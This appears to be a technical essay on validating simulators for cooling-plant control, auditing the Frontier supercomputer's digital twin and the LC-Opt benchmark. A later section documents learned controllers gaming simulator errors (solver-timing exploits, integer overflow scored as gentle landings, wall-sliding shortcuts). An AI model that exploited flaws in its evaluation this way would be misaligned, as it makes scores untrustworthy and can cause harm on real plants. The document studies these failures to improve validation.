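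The record does not help determine $C$ either, because heat capacity only matters when the temperature changes. If $C$ were 60 kJ per degree instead of 80, a six-second power cut would warm the machine by 10 °C instead of 7.5 °C. Even the more cautious controller, which holds the pump at 0.90, would then exceed the limit, peaking at 41.1 °C.

Feedback can also make a control action appear to have the opposite effect. Suppose a controller speeds up the pump when the machine gets hot, and the heat load isn't logged. At 90 kW, the pump runs at 0.60 and the machine stays at 35.0 °C. At 130 kW, the pump runs at 0.80 and the machine stays at 36.3 °C. Faster pumping goes with a hotter machine in the log, so a model that learns only from the log may predict that raising the pump speed from 0.60 to 0.80 will warm the machine by 1.3 °C. At 90 kW, that change would actually cool it by almost 4 °C.

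Goldfeder and colleagues found an error of this kind. They trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, on records from a building and then changed the amount of cooling in its input. The network predicted that more cooling would make the room warmer. The paper does not give a cause, but closed-loop records could easily produce this error.

Their own network is constrained so that extra cooling always lowers the predicted temperature. It predicted room temperature over 24 hours with an average error of 0.3 °C, and its responses were much closer to measured ones than the LSTM's were. However, the constraint guarantees only the direction of the response, not its size, which determines whether controller A overheats the machine.

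### Tests that show how the plant responds

The remedy is to make the plant do something different, for example with a step test, in which an engineer takes the controller out of the loop, suddenly changes one command and records the response. If the pump drops from 0.70 to 0.60, the machine warms from 34.3 °C towards 36.7 °C. The final temperature gives $h$ at the new speed, and how quickly the machine warms gives $C$. Engineers usually measure this with the time constant, which *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) defines as the time a component needs to complete 63.2% of its response to a step. For the pump it is $C/(hu)$, or 13 seconds if $C$ is 80 and 10 seconds if $C$ is 60.

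A single step reveals little about delays and fast changes. To study these, engineers use deliberate excitation, such as switching the pump between 0.60 and 0.80 at irregular times for an hour. The schedule should be independent of the temperature and the heat, because the confusion in the log arose when pump speed depended on them. Short pulses help reveal the motor's lag, and long ones show how the machine settles.

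Operators may not want anyone to experiment near the temperature limit, but tests far from it can provide some of the same information. The engineer can measure $h$ at a speed of 0.52 by running the machine at half load. With 50 kW of heat, it settles at 29.6 °C if $h$ is 10 and at 30.7 °C if $h$ is 9, a difference that a decent thermometer can detect. The engineer can then raise the load in small steps, with the trip set at 39 °C and a person at the switch. Some tests near the limit are still necessary because valves open fully and pumps reach top speed there, and a model that fits at half load may not include that behaviour.

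Fault records provide test data without new experiments. Readings taken every second during one real power cut would show how fast the machine warms, and therefore $C$. Some fault data is public. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a dataset of heating and cooling systems running with and without labelled faults. Keeping a few faults and step tests out of the calibration is also useful, because predicting an unfamiliar fault correctly is a much harder test of a simulator than predicting another ordinary day.

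### Parameters that fit equally well

Zhan and colleagues tested how much the choice of calibration data matters. They calibrated simpler models against a detailed simulation of a house, which they used in place of a real building so that they knew the true answer.

The first experiment used three models of a house in Hawaii, each fitted to the house's total electricity use over a year by adjusting only the power of the appliances and the efficiency of the cooling system. For total use, all three had hourly errors below 20% and monthly errors below 5%, the limits in a widely used measurement protocol. But their hourly errors for cooling alone were 28%, 52% and 77%. The models overestimated the electricity used for cooling and underestimated the electricity used elsewhere, so the totals stayed within the limits.

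The second experiment had three unknowns: how much sunlight the windows let in, how much air leaked, and how efficient the cooling system was. With the air conditioning always available, two separate clusters of parameter values fitted four days of cooling-power data equally well. Adding room-temperature data brought the clusters closer together but did not merge them. When the researchers switched the cooling off for the last two days, only one set of values remained.

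Even these values were 10 to 20% away from the true ones. The simple model left out some of the detailed model's physics, such as the way a real cooling system makes the temperature fluctuate around its setpoint, and calibration shifted the parameters to compensate. Over a full year, the simple model predicted energy use better with the wrong values than with the true ones. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are right. Wrong parameters may not matter if the controller only operates in familiar conditions, but a new controller often enters unfamiliar ones. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing every calibrated model on new periods, and adding tests on other outputs and outside the calibrated range if the application needs them.

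The same thing happened when Goldfeder and colleagues calibrated their simulator to a real building. The simulator originally had no thermal radiation, and calibration chose a rate of heat exchange with the outside air that was too high for the weather. They think the high rate was probably compensating for the missing radiation. Six of the nine calibrated values also ended up at or next to the edge of the allowed range. The heat capacity of the outer walls, for example, came out at 2,499 with a maximum of 2,500. A value that close to the limit may no longer describe the wall's actual heat capacity.

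### Calibration with a discrepancy term

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to calibrate a model while admitting that it is wrong. They write each measurement as

$$y(x) = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ stands for the conditions, such as pump speed and heat, and $\eta(x,\theta)$ is the simulator's prediction with parameters $\theta$. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is the error that would remain even with the best parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise of the sensor. The calibration is Bayesian. It starts from a range of plausible values for $\theta$ and plausible shapes for $\delta$, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the measurements. The result is a whole distribution of parameter values (the posterior) instead of a single best set.

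Including the discrepancy term $\delta$ greatly increases the stated uncertainty. Suppose the thermometer has a random error of 0.5 °C and the engineer takes 10,000 readings at a pump speed of 0.70. The random errors nearly cancel in the average, so a calibration without $\delta$ would report $h$ as 10 plus or minus 0.0035, which is far too precise for such a crude equation. If the engineer allows for a discrepancy of about 1 °C, the uncertainty becomes plus or minus 0.7, and more readings at that speed will not reduce it.

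The method has a well-known weakness. If the machine runs 1 °C warmer than the simulator predicts, $h$ may be too high or the simulator may omit a source of heat, and measurements at one speed fit both explanations. To tell them apart, the engineer needs outside knowledge, such as the pump's data sheet or a limit on how large the missing heat could be. Kennedy and O'Hagan also assume that $\delta$ is similar under similar conditions, so the measurements provide little information about it at pump speeds far from those tested. The uncertainty should widen at those speeds, and if it stays narrow, the result may be overconfident.

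The formula applies the correction $\delta$ to the prediction after the simulator has run, so a controller inside the simulation would never react to it. A benchmark therefore needs the correction in the pump equation, for instance as a few unknown kilowatts added to $Q$.

### A family of plants

The benchmark can then contain many simulators, each with parameter values drawn from the posterior, instead of one with the best-fitting values. Each agrees with the measurements, and the controller has to cope with all of them. The values for each simulator should be drawn as a complete set, because if $h$ came from one set and $C$ from another, some of the resulting simulators would no longer fit the data.

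A family also shows which measurement to take next. With the pump at 0.90, the machine is at 31.1 °C when a power cut begins and can warm by 8.9 °C before it reaches the limit. A six-second cut adds 600 kJ, so the controller passes on every plant with a $C$ above 67.5 kJ per degree. If $C$ ranges from 60 to 100 across the family, the controller passes on some plants and fails on others, so the result is undecided. If a step test narrows the range to between 72 and 88, the controller passes on every plant in it, and a more exact value of $C$ is unnecessary for this claim.

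Reporting the results plant by plant is better than reporting one average. If a controller breaks the limit in every run on one plant in ten and never on the other nine, the average violation rate is 10%, but the operator owns only one plant, where the rate will be either 0 or 100%. A useful report would give the share of plants on which the controller fails, the worst result and the parameter values that led to it.

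Jadhav and Liu use a very small family. They had no pump curves for Frontier, so they assumed that pump power rises with the flow to the power of 2, 2.5 or 3, and found that their recommended control strategy would save 21 to 28% of the cooling energy. This is a reasonable way to support a claim about energy. The exponent affects how much electricity the pump uses but not how the water carries off heat, so a claim about temperature would need a different family.

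### What one building benchmark published

The Smart Buildings Control Suite is a good example of how far published validation goes, because its documentation is unusually open. The benchmark, developed with support from Google, contains records from 11 North American buildings and a simulator in which a controller sets the temperatures of the hot water and of the air supplied to the rooms. To calibrate the simulator for a two-storey building in California, Goldfeder and colleagues ran 4,000 trials to fit nine parameters to data from two days in July 2023. They then predicted the third day with an average error of 0.56 °C, compared with 1.62 °C before calibration. They also published the parameter values, the search limits and maps of the errors in each part of the building.

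This tests the simulator on held-out data, which many studies don't do. But the test day immediately followed the two calibration days, and the simulator replayed the commands of the building's existing controller. The test therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the simulator would be in winter, or with a learned controller that behaves differently.

The average also hides a pattern in the errors. By the end of the test day, the simulated building was too cold around the edge and too warm in much of the first floor's interior, and its temperatures followed the daily rise and fall less closely than the real ones did. For checking whether any room gets uncomfortably hot, these errors would matter more than the 0.56 °C average.

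The calibration compares only temperatures, although the benchmark's reward also depends on electricity, gas and carbon emissions. Goldfeder and colleagues trained two kinds of reinforcement-learning controller in the simulator and compared them there with the building's existing controller. They say they have no results from deploying a trained controller in these buildings. Their stated aim was a fast simulator of low to medium fidelity that a technician could set up for a new building in a few hours. Giving up some fidelity for speed and easy setup seems sensible for developing and comparing learning methods, but the published evidence gives little support for claims about what a controller will do in a particular building.

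Other building benchmarks differ in whether there is a real building to compare with. BOPTEST is a collection of simulated buildings for testing controllers, hosted by the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA). One of the buildings in IBPSA's *Test Cases* is Infrax, a real four-storey office near Brussels, where an engineer could in principle run a step test. Another, a French home, is meant to be typical of new dwellings, so there is no particular building to measure.

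Developers who simulate imaginary buildings often compare their program with other programs. *A Highly Configurable Framework for Large-Scale Thermal Building Data Generation* (2025) calls its building model validated because its results on a set of standard test cases fall within the range produced by established simulation tools. These ranges can be wide. For one test room without heating or cooling, the programs' estimates of the year's highest temperature range from 64.9 to 69.5 °C. For another room, the highest estimate of yearly heating demand is 70% above the lowest. A result inside the range is good evidence against a gross programming error, but the comparison involves no measurements, so it is closer to verification than to validation.

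The records in the Smart Buildings suite are public and cover up to four years per building, so other researchers could test the simulator on different seasons. Finding out how the buildings respond to unfamiliar commands would be harder, because the sensors recorded the data while the existing controllers were running. Somebody would have to change the settings in a real building and measure the response.

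## A worked case: the cooling plant of the Frontier supercomputer

Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, draws about 17 megawatts on an average day, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Its cooling plant is a good case to audit because researchers have published a description of the plant, a digital twin, a comparison of the twin with telemetry, and a benchmark in which learned controllers operate a modified version of the twin.

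### Three loops of water

Heat leaves Frontier through three loops of water, passing from one to the next through heat exchangers that keep the water separate. The loop nearest the processors runs through 74 cabinets. Coolant is supplied by 25 cooling distribution units (CDUs), each of which has its own pumps and heat exchanger and serves two or three cabinets. The CDUs pass the heat to an intermediate loop, where four large pumps move about 350 litres of water a second. The outermost loop carries water to cooling towers on the roof, where fans draw air past it and some of it evaporates. Evaporation cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature (the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth), so cooling is hardest in hot, humid weather.

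Each CDU sends coolant to its cabinets, and the plant's existing controls keep that coolant at a set temperature. The controls also switch pumps, heat exchangers and towers on and off as the load changes.

### The digital twin

*A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024) presents ExaDigiT, an open-source framework for digital twins of supercomputers, with Frontier as the first case. One module estimates how much electricity the computing jobs use. Another simulates how the cooling plant responds to the resulting heat. Its inputs are the heat at each of the 25 coolant distribution units (CDUs) and the wet-bulb temperature. For every 15 seconds of simulated time, it returns 317 values, including temperatures, pressures, flows and pump power.

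The cooling model is a lumped model, like the pump equation but with many more parts. Kumar, Greenwood and colleagues list its simplifications in *Thermo-Fluid Modeling Framework for Supercomputer Digital Twins*. They replaced the pipes with volumes of water and resistances to flow, and tuned the resistances to match telemetry. They treated the cabinets as simple volumes and modelled four of the five towers, which were enough for the data they studied. They warn that leaving out the pipes makes the model less accurate during sharp transitions. They also had not yet added the plant's fail-safe logic.

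These economies suit a study of energy use better than a claim about short temperature peaks, which tend to occur in sharp transitions.

### One day of telemetry

Brewer and colleagues validated the cooling model on about 24 hours of telemetry from 7 April 2024. They ran it with the recorded weather and heat as inputs and compared its outputs with the sensor readings.

The headline result is that the model's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the computer's, was within 1.4% of the value from telemetry. A small error in PUE can hide a large error in cooling power, because cooling uses so little power compared with the computer that the ratio is always close to 1. If cooling uses 4% as much power as the computer, the true PUE is 1.04. A prediction 1.4% too high would be about 1.055, which would overstate the cooling power by more than a third.

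Brewer and colleagues plot modeled flows, return temperatures and pressures that follow the measurements well, and they describe the errors as within reasonable bounds. The exception was the temperature of the coolant going to the cabinets, which fluctuated more in the model than in the plant, where it stayed close to its setpoint. They say this discrepancy needs further investigation. This temperature affects whether the processors stay cool more directly than any other temperature in the model.

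The heat input also makes the test easier. Brewer and colleagues calculated it from the cooling water itself:

$$H = \rho\,c\,q\,\Delta T$$

where $q$ is the measured flow, $\Delta T$ the measured change in temperature at the heat exchanger, and $\rho$ and $c$ the density and heat capacity of water. The model therefore received exactly the heat that the water was known to have carried. In ordinary use, ExaDigiT has to estimate this heat as 94.5% of the electricity that the cabinets draw, and the validation skipped that step. Heat measured in the water has also already passed through the metal of the servers, which smooths out short bursts.

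A much longer test in the same paper evaluates the power module, not the cooling model. Brewer and colleagues replayed 183 days of Frontier's records, from September 2023 to 18 March 2024. Their summary of the replay covers jobs, electricity, conversion losses and carbon emissions, but no temperatures or flows, and the replay ends almost three weeks before the day used for the cooling validation. Because the abstract mentions six months of telemetry, readers could easily mistake this test for evidence about cooling.

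The companion papers add other checks. Kumar and colleagues compare both individual components and the whole system with data. *Thermo-Fluid Modeling Framework for Supercomputing Digital Twins*, by Greenwood, Kumar and Brewer, describes rebuilding the model in a more flexible form. It used small test simulations to confirm that the rebuilt parts gave the expected results, which is verification rather than validation.

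### A year of data from the same plant

Jadhav and Liu used far more data. They built their own model of Frontier's intermediate loop and compared it with 47,186 records, taken every ten minutes throughout 2023. Their errors were 2.0 to 2.7%, the figures compared earlier with those of the pump simulator. However, how the dataset was assembled makes this a much weaker test than its length suggests.

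Their model predicts the temperature of the water returning from the CDUs:

$$\hat T_{\text{return}} = T_{\text{supply}} + \frac{Q}{\dot m\,c}$$

where $Q$ is the heat, $\dot m$ the flow and $c$ the coolant's heat capacity. Jadhav and Liu discovered that nobody had measured $Q$ independently. Whoever compiled the dataset had calculated it from the same flows and temperatures, as $Q = \dot m\,c'\,(T_{\text{return}} - T_{\text{supply}})$ with a fixed $c'$ of 3,709 joules per kilogram and degree. With that value in the model, every prediction would have been perfect. To avoid the circularity, they set $c$ to 3,500, a standard value for a mixture of glycol and water, and they call the remaining 6% gap a genuine test of the model.

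It is hard to agree with them on this. Putting the formula for $Q$ into the model gives

$$\hat T_{\text{return}} - T_{\text{supply}} = \frac{3709}{3500}\,(T_{\text{return}} - T_{\text{supply}})$$

so the predicted temperature rise is always 6% above the measured one, whatever the plant does. In the branch with the most heat, the average rise was 13.8 °C. Six percent of that is 0.8 °C, which accounts for most of the reported error of 0.9 °C. If a blocked pipe had doubled the temperature rise one afternoon, the model would have matched that to within 6% too.

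The model also assumes a steady state, so it does not cover the minutes after a sudden change in load, and Jadhav and Liu recommend transient validation. Like most closed-loop data, the records also have gaps. The pumps ran at roughly 200 kg/s in winter and 350 to 400 kg/s in summer, so there is little evidence about low flow on a hot day. A year of this data is still useful for showing which conditions the plant has been in.

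### From a text file to a benchmark

Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, turned the twin into a benchmark for learned controllers. Most of them work at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and three are Oak Ridge engineers who had worked on the twin. Building a simulated plant takes four steps:

1. A text file in the JSON format lists the towers, cabinets, pumps, valves and sensors, and how they nest inside one another.
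2. A program called AutoCSM reads the file and assembles a model from prepared parts. The model is in Modelica, a language in which engineers write down the physical equations and leave the method of solving them to the software.
3. A compiler turns the model into a functional mock-up unit (FMU), a self-contained program with standard inputs and outputs.
4. A Python wrapper gives the FMU the Gymnasium interface, through which controllers run the simulated plant.

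Anyone can simulate a different plant by editing the text file. This is convenient for research, but the file can also describe a plant that nobody has built, and the benchmark will run just as well. The main experiments use five cabinets and two towers. Each cabinet has three blade groups, which are sets of servers that share one branch of the coolant flow.

### Two control problems

One learned controller runs the towers. It observes the power use of each tower cell, the temperature of the water leaving the towers and the wet-bulb temperature, and it moves the setpoint for that water up or down. The other runs the cabinets. It observes the temperature and heat of each blade group and chooses the temperature of the coolant, the pump flow and the openings of the three valves that divide the flow. Their rewards at each step are

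$$r_{\text{tower}} = -\sum P_{ij} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{cabinet}} = -\sum T_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the power used by cell $j$ of tower $i$, and $T_{ij}$ the temperature of blade group $j$ in cabinet $i$.

Neither formula contains a temperature limit. Cooling a blade group from 25 to 24 °C earns the same reward as cooling it from 41 to 40 °C, and there is no separate constraint of the kind used in constrained reinforcement learning. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Sustain-LC Documentation*, which covers the same software under another name, describes the aim as maintaining target temperatures, but the published reward contains no target. The published average rewards are all positive, but minus a sum of temperatures would be negative, so the training code presumably shifts or rescales them.

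### The scores

Naug and colleagues compare the learned controllers with a set of rules adapted from ASHRAE's Guideline 36, which they acknowledge was not written for data centres. The rules let the coolant warm by 0.1 °C at a time while no cabinet needs more cooling, and cool it by at least 0.6 °C when enough cabinets do. The main score is the percentage of time that blade groups spend between 20 and 40 °C.

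With five cabinets, the best learned controllers raised this score from 76.92% to 95.63% and cut average tower power from 237 to 207 kW, or 13%. Valves turned out to be essential. A learned cabinet controller without them managed only 64.91%, and adding them brought it to 77.13%, about level with the rules. Most of the remaining gain came from training shared policies for all the cabinets and all the towers, which reached 90.46%. (LC-Opt also includes language-model controllers trained to imitate the learned policies.)

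Naug and colleagues then ran the policy trained on five cabinets in larger plants without retraining it:

| Cabinets | Towers | Time in band, rules | Time in band, learned | Tower power, rules | Tower power, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 76.9% | 95.6% | 237 kW | 207 kW |
| 10 | 2 | 71.9% | 96.3% | 390 kW | 389 kW |
| 15 | 2 | 68.2% | 86.2% | 549 kW | 561 kW |
| 20 | 3 | 75.3% | 94.1% | 923 kW | 871 kW |
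| 25 | 4 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 1,382 kW | 1,110 kW |

The learned policy kept the blade groups in the band for longer in every plant, although it was trained on only one of them. The energy savings were much less consistent, ranging from 20% with 25 cabinets to almost nothing with 10, and with 15 cabinets the learned policy used 2% more power than the rules. The rules achieved their best score, 83.1%, with 25 cabinets, although Naug and colleagues say in a slide presentation of the work that the rules' performance collapses at that size.

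The size of the gain also depends on the learning algorithm. The results above come from proximal policy optimisation. When Naug and colleagues repeated the five-cabinet experiment with soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, the same design still performed best on temperature, but its figures were 84.33% and 225 kW. A learned tower controller with rule-based cabinets scored 79.21% with one algorithm and 44.61% with the other.

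### What the temperature band leaves out

A score of 95.63% means that blade groups spent 4.37% of the time, or about an hour a day, outside the band. That hour could be harmless. The band has a lower limit to keep idle servers from raising the score, so time at 19 °C counts against a controller as much as time at 60 °C, and a controller that overcools for 10% of the time would score worse than one that overheats for 5%. But the hour could also include a single long excursion that damages hardware, since the score doesn't record how hot a blade group became or for how long at a stretch.

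For at least some of the time outside the band, temperatures were above it. In one logged example from the learned policy, the three blade groups of a cabinet were at 44.6, 41.3 and 42.7 °C. Naug and colleagues mention that one blade group tended to get less coolant and sometimes ran slightly warm, which an average over all groups can hide. To support a claim about overheating, the benchmark would need to report time above 40 °C separately, and the highest temperature in each blade group. The simulator already computes these temperatures, so reporting them would take little extra work.

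### Beyond the validated model

The comparison with telemetry covered the plant down to the CDUs. It did not cover the blade groups and their valves, on which LC-Opt's best results depend. Kumar and colleagues explain that Frontier's control systems act only at the level of the CDUs, so ordinary telemetry cannot show how a cabinet would respond to a controller that moves such valves. LC-Opt also requires the three valve openings to add up to 1, so a controller cannot close all three a little at once, which on real pipes would raise the pressure and reduce the total flow.

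One of the additions is deliberately unrealistic. Naug and colleagues pass the heat of each blade group through a polynomial with a quadratic term, and say they do this to make the problem hard for both learned and rule-based controllers. That is reasonable for a benchmark of learning methods, but it means the simulated temperatures are not intended to match Frontier's.

The learned controllers then take the model into conditions that the validation did not cover. On the validation day, the plant held the coolant's temperature steady, whereas a learned controller may keep changing it. In another logged example, two of the three blade groups were above 40 °C and the learned policy commanded coolant at 40.95 °C, which could not have brought them back below the limit. By comparison, the water supplied to the CDUs reached 33.6 °C in the July week that Jadhav and Liu chose as the peak of thermal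 stress. The rules cannot command coolant above 30 °C, so the two sides of the comparison did not have the same commands available. The learned policy also commanded flows of 28 to 31 kg/s in the logged examples that state a unit, whereas Kumar and colleagues give a CDU's flow as about 250 to 300 gallons a minute, or 16 to 19 kg/s.

Judging by their power use, the larger configurations seem quite unlike Frontier. The 25-cabinet configuration is closest to Frontier in size, and its towers use 1,382 kW under the rules. In Jadhav and Liu's model of Frontier, the tower fans average about 150 kW over the year. Their fan model is rough and the periods differ, but this hardly seems enough to explain a factor of nine. A saving in kilowatts would therefore not carry over to the real plant, though a percentage saving might.

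LC-Opt's default heat and weather data also come from a single day, 7 April 2024, which is the day used for the validation. The installation guide calls this a cold-day dataset. The default weather is therefore within the range that Brewer and colleagues checked, but it gives no evidence about how the simulator performs in July conditions. Naug and colleagues plan to add other weather and workloads.

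### The case for the benchmark

Naug and colleagues have good answers to much of this. Nobody would train a policy from scratch on a working supercomputer, and before LC-Opt, research groups had no open, detailed liquid-cooling test bed on which to compare methods. LC-Opt starts from a physical model of a real plant, built with its operators. Naug and colleagues describe it as the foundation for later tests, with trials on physical hardware before any controller is used on a production system. Better control could also save power. Jadhav and Liu found that Frontier typically pumped one and a half times as much water as it needed to stay within their temperature limit. If pump power rises with the cube of the flow, the pumps used more than three times the power they needed.

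The teams strengthened their case by publishing their equations, default data, logged actions and unfavourable results. Most of the gaps described here would not be visible otherwise. Other centres can also repeat the exercise on their own plants. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, Hewlett Packard Enterprise has already used ExaDigiT to build digital twins of supercomputers in Finland, France and Australia.

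LC-Opt is well suited to developing and debugging learning methods, and its day of validation is more than many such benchmarks have. It also gives fairly good evidence about rankings inside the simulator, since the learned policy stayed in the band longer than the rules at all five sizes. It is much less certain that the policy would do so at Oak Ridge, because the rules are not Frontier's own control system and the advantage depends on simulated valves that nobody has compared with measurements. The 4.37% is not a violation rate for Frontier, and simulated runs cannot show that the plant would never exceed 40 °C.

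Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Oak Ridge could run a step test on one CDU by raising its coolant setpoint a few degrees for an hour, which would affect at most three of the 74 cabinets. The response would show whether the extra fluctuation in the twin's supply temperature comes from a badly tuned controller or from physics missing from the twin, such as the effects of the pipes. The valves would need a separate rig, and Naug and colleagues plan to use a small physical cooling loop to check both the twin and the trained controllers.

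## How learning controllers find and use simulator errors

Suppose the pump simulator updates the temperature every four seconds, using the pump speed at the start of each step, but adds up electricity use every second. This causes no error for a controller that holds the pump at 0.70, and the simulated machine settles at the correct temperature of 34.3 °C. But a policy trained in the same simulator, with a clock among its observations, can learn to run the pump only during the one second in four that the solver samples. The simulated machine then stays at 34.3 °C while its electricity use falls by three quarters. On the plant, the same policy would let the machine heat up to about 77 °C.

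A fixed controller runs into a simulator's errors by accident, and they can hurt it as easily as help it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, the audit of robot benchmarks described earlier, found 21 failures on one task that involved faulty contact physics. Replaying the same commands with a contact margin of 1 mm turned 19 of them into successes. Training shifts the balance toward errors that help, because a policy learns to avoid glitches that lower its score and repeat those that raise it.

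This is why a small average error on recorded data says little about a simulator that people train in. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit again and again. They propose to judge a simulator $\hat M$ of a plant $M$ by its worst case over all the policies $\pi$ that training might produce:

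$$\max_{\pi}\ \bigl|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\bigr|$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward, or its expected cost if the claim is about safety. The four-second simulator has a very large error by this measure, even though it has no error for constant pump speeds.

### The best of a hundred

Even without glitches, a policy picked for having the best simulated score will usually perform worse on the plant than in the simulator. Suppose a developer trains 100 policies, all of which would let the machine peak at 41 °C on the plant. The simulator's estimate of each peak has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 °C. In the simulator, about 16 of the policies will then stay below 40 °C, and the best one will peak at about 38.5 °C.

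Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions. No single estimate is biased, but the winning estimate is, because a lucky error helps an option to win. For $n$ equally good options the average overestimate is

$$s \cdot n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. That gives 0.85 $s$ for three options and 1.54 $s$ for ten, figures that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces, and about 2.5 $s$ for a hundred. For a thousand it is still only 3.2 $s$.

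The effect is smaller when some policies are much better than others, and when the errors are correlated. If the errors of any two policies have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate halves to about 1.25 $s$. Correlation is likely here because all the policies run in the same simulator, but an error they share still biases every estimate. If the simulator's $h$ is too high, for example, every policy appears to run cooler than it does.

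Rerunning the winning policy in the same simulator doesn't remove the bias from having selected it there. More runs average out random variation, but the simulator error that made the policy win is present in every run. A test on the plant, or in a simulator that wasn't used to choose the policy, removes this bias.

Training itself has the same bias, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show. They consider a developer who draws $n$ simulators with random parameters $\xi$ and trains the policy parameters $\theta$ for the highest average score $\hat J_n(\theta)$ over those $n$. The "simulation optimization bias" is

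$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Bigr] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\theta,\xi)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

The first term is the score the developer expects to see after training, and the second is the best average score that any policy can achieve over all possible simulators. The difference is never negative, even if the parameter errors average to zero. In the pump example, calibration errors that average to zero can similarly lead to policies that break the 40 °C limit. Let the true $h$ be 10, and let calibration return 9 or 11 with equal chance. A policy that saves electricity will pump just fast enough to hold the simulated machine at 40 °C. With $h = 9$ that takes a speed of 0.556, and the real machine settles at 38 °C. With $h = 11$ it takes 0.455, and the real machine settles at 42 °C. No simulated run breaks the limit, but half of the resulting policies break it on the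 real machine.

These calculations assume modest, well-behaved errors. The switching policy at the start of this section found an error of more than 40 °C, which a normal distribution fitted to ordinary runs would not have predicted.

### Documented cases

Researchers have known about such exploits for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from people who breed simulated creatures and controllers by keeping the highest scorers in each generation. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve swimmers in a simulator that used Euler's method, the simple solver from the pump example. Some twitched small body parts so fast that the integration errors added up to free energy, which pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In later work on soft robots, the simulator used a longer time step for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures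 with very few cells evolved. They sank into the ground between steps, and the force the program applied to push them out moved them along.

The example closest to a safety test is from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing.

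Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how much one exploit distorted a benchmark. They ran nine navigation policies, trained in the indoor simulator Habitat, in a real room and in a scanned copy of it, for 810 runs in all. In Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Nearly all of them succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18. With sliding switched off and no random error in the simulated movements, the correlation rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, it rose from 0.603 to 0.875.

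The improved figures are probably slightly too high, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one that gave the best correlation on these same nine policies. This is the same selection effect, applied to simulators. The best setting also had perfectly accurate movements, which no real robot has, and they suggest that their model of the movement errors may have been wrong. Still, a rise from 0.18 to 0.844 seems too large to be luck alone, and the sliding is clearly visible in the recorded paths.

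In recent cases, the simulator is itself a neural network. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot, and trained it on 200 seconds of recorded walking. Policies trained inside three rebuilt versions earned simulated scores between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the original. Singh then tested all four policies in a conventional physics simulator as a stand-in for the robot. The three high-scoring policies fell in every episode, while the policy trained in the original fell in 10% of episodes.

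The recording contained no falls, so the networks could not learn what a fall looks like. At most 0.2% of the episodes they simulated ended in one. Singh used no hardware and built the test physics by hand, but a policy that falls every time in ordinary rigid-body physics is unlikely to walk on a real robot.

Learning controllers do not always exploit simulator errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a policy trained only in a digital twin of a house, which then ran the real house's heating without further training and with few comfort violations. The twin's estimates of heat from sunshine were noticeably wrong. But the policy kept the supply water close to 34 °C, and a house warms and cools slowly, so perhaps an exploit could not have done much harm.

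### Leaving the validation domain

Nothing in training keeps a policy in the conditions where measurements were taken. Training may even move the policy away from them, because calibration has already removed the errors that the measurements could reveal, and the errors left to exploit are elsewhere.

A robotic fish from ETH Zurich shows this clearly. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained its controller in a very simple fluid model, in which thrust depends only on how fast the tail is moving at that instant:

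$$v = A \cdot 2\pi f, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2$$

In this model, a wide, slow stroke (large amplitude $A$, low frequency $f$) gives the same thrust as a tiny, fast flutter. In real water the thrust differs, because a tail leaves swirls behind it that the model omits. A policy with direct control of the motor settled on the flutter. Capping the motor's speed did not prevent this, because the policy could make the strokes even smaller and faster.

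The team had fitted the fluid model to tail beats between 1 and 4 Hz, so they could check how much of each policy's motion stayed in the measured range. They split the tail's velocity into frequencies and calculated the share of power below 4 Hz, which was 92% for the runs used in the fitting and 44% for the unconstrained policy. They never tested that policy on the real fish and say they had no measurements with which to judge the flutter, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

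The same comparison is possible for any plant. Write each moment of a simulated run as a point $x$ that contains the state and the action, and compute its distance to the nearest measured point $x_i$, with every variable divided by its standard deviation $\sigma$ in the data:

$$d(x) = \min_i \left\lVert \frac{x - x_i}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

The distances need a reference for comparison, such as the distances for a controller that operated within the data. By a similar measure, the policies that always fell in Singh's test were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original team's walking policy, and the policy that fell in 10% of episodes was 1.9 times further.

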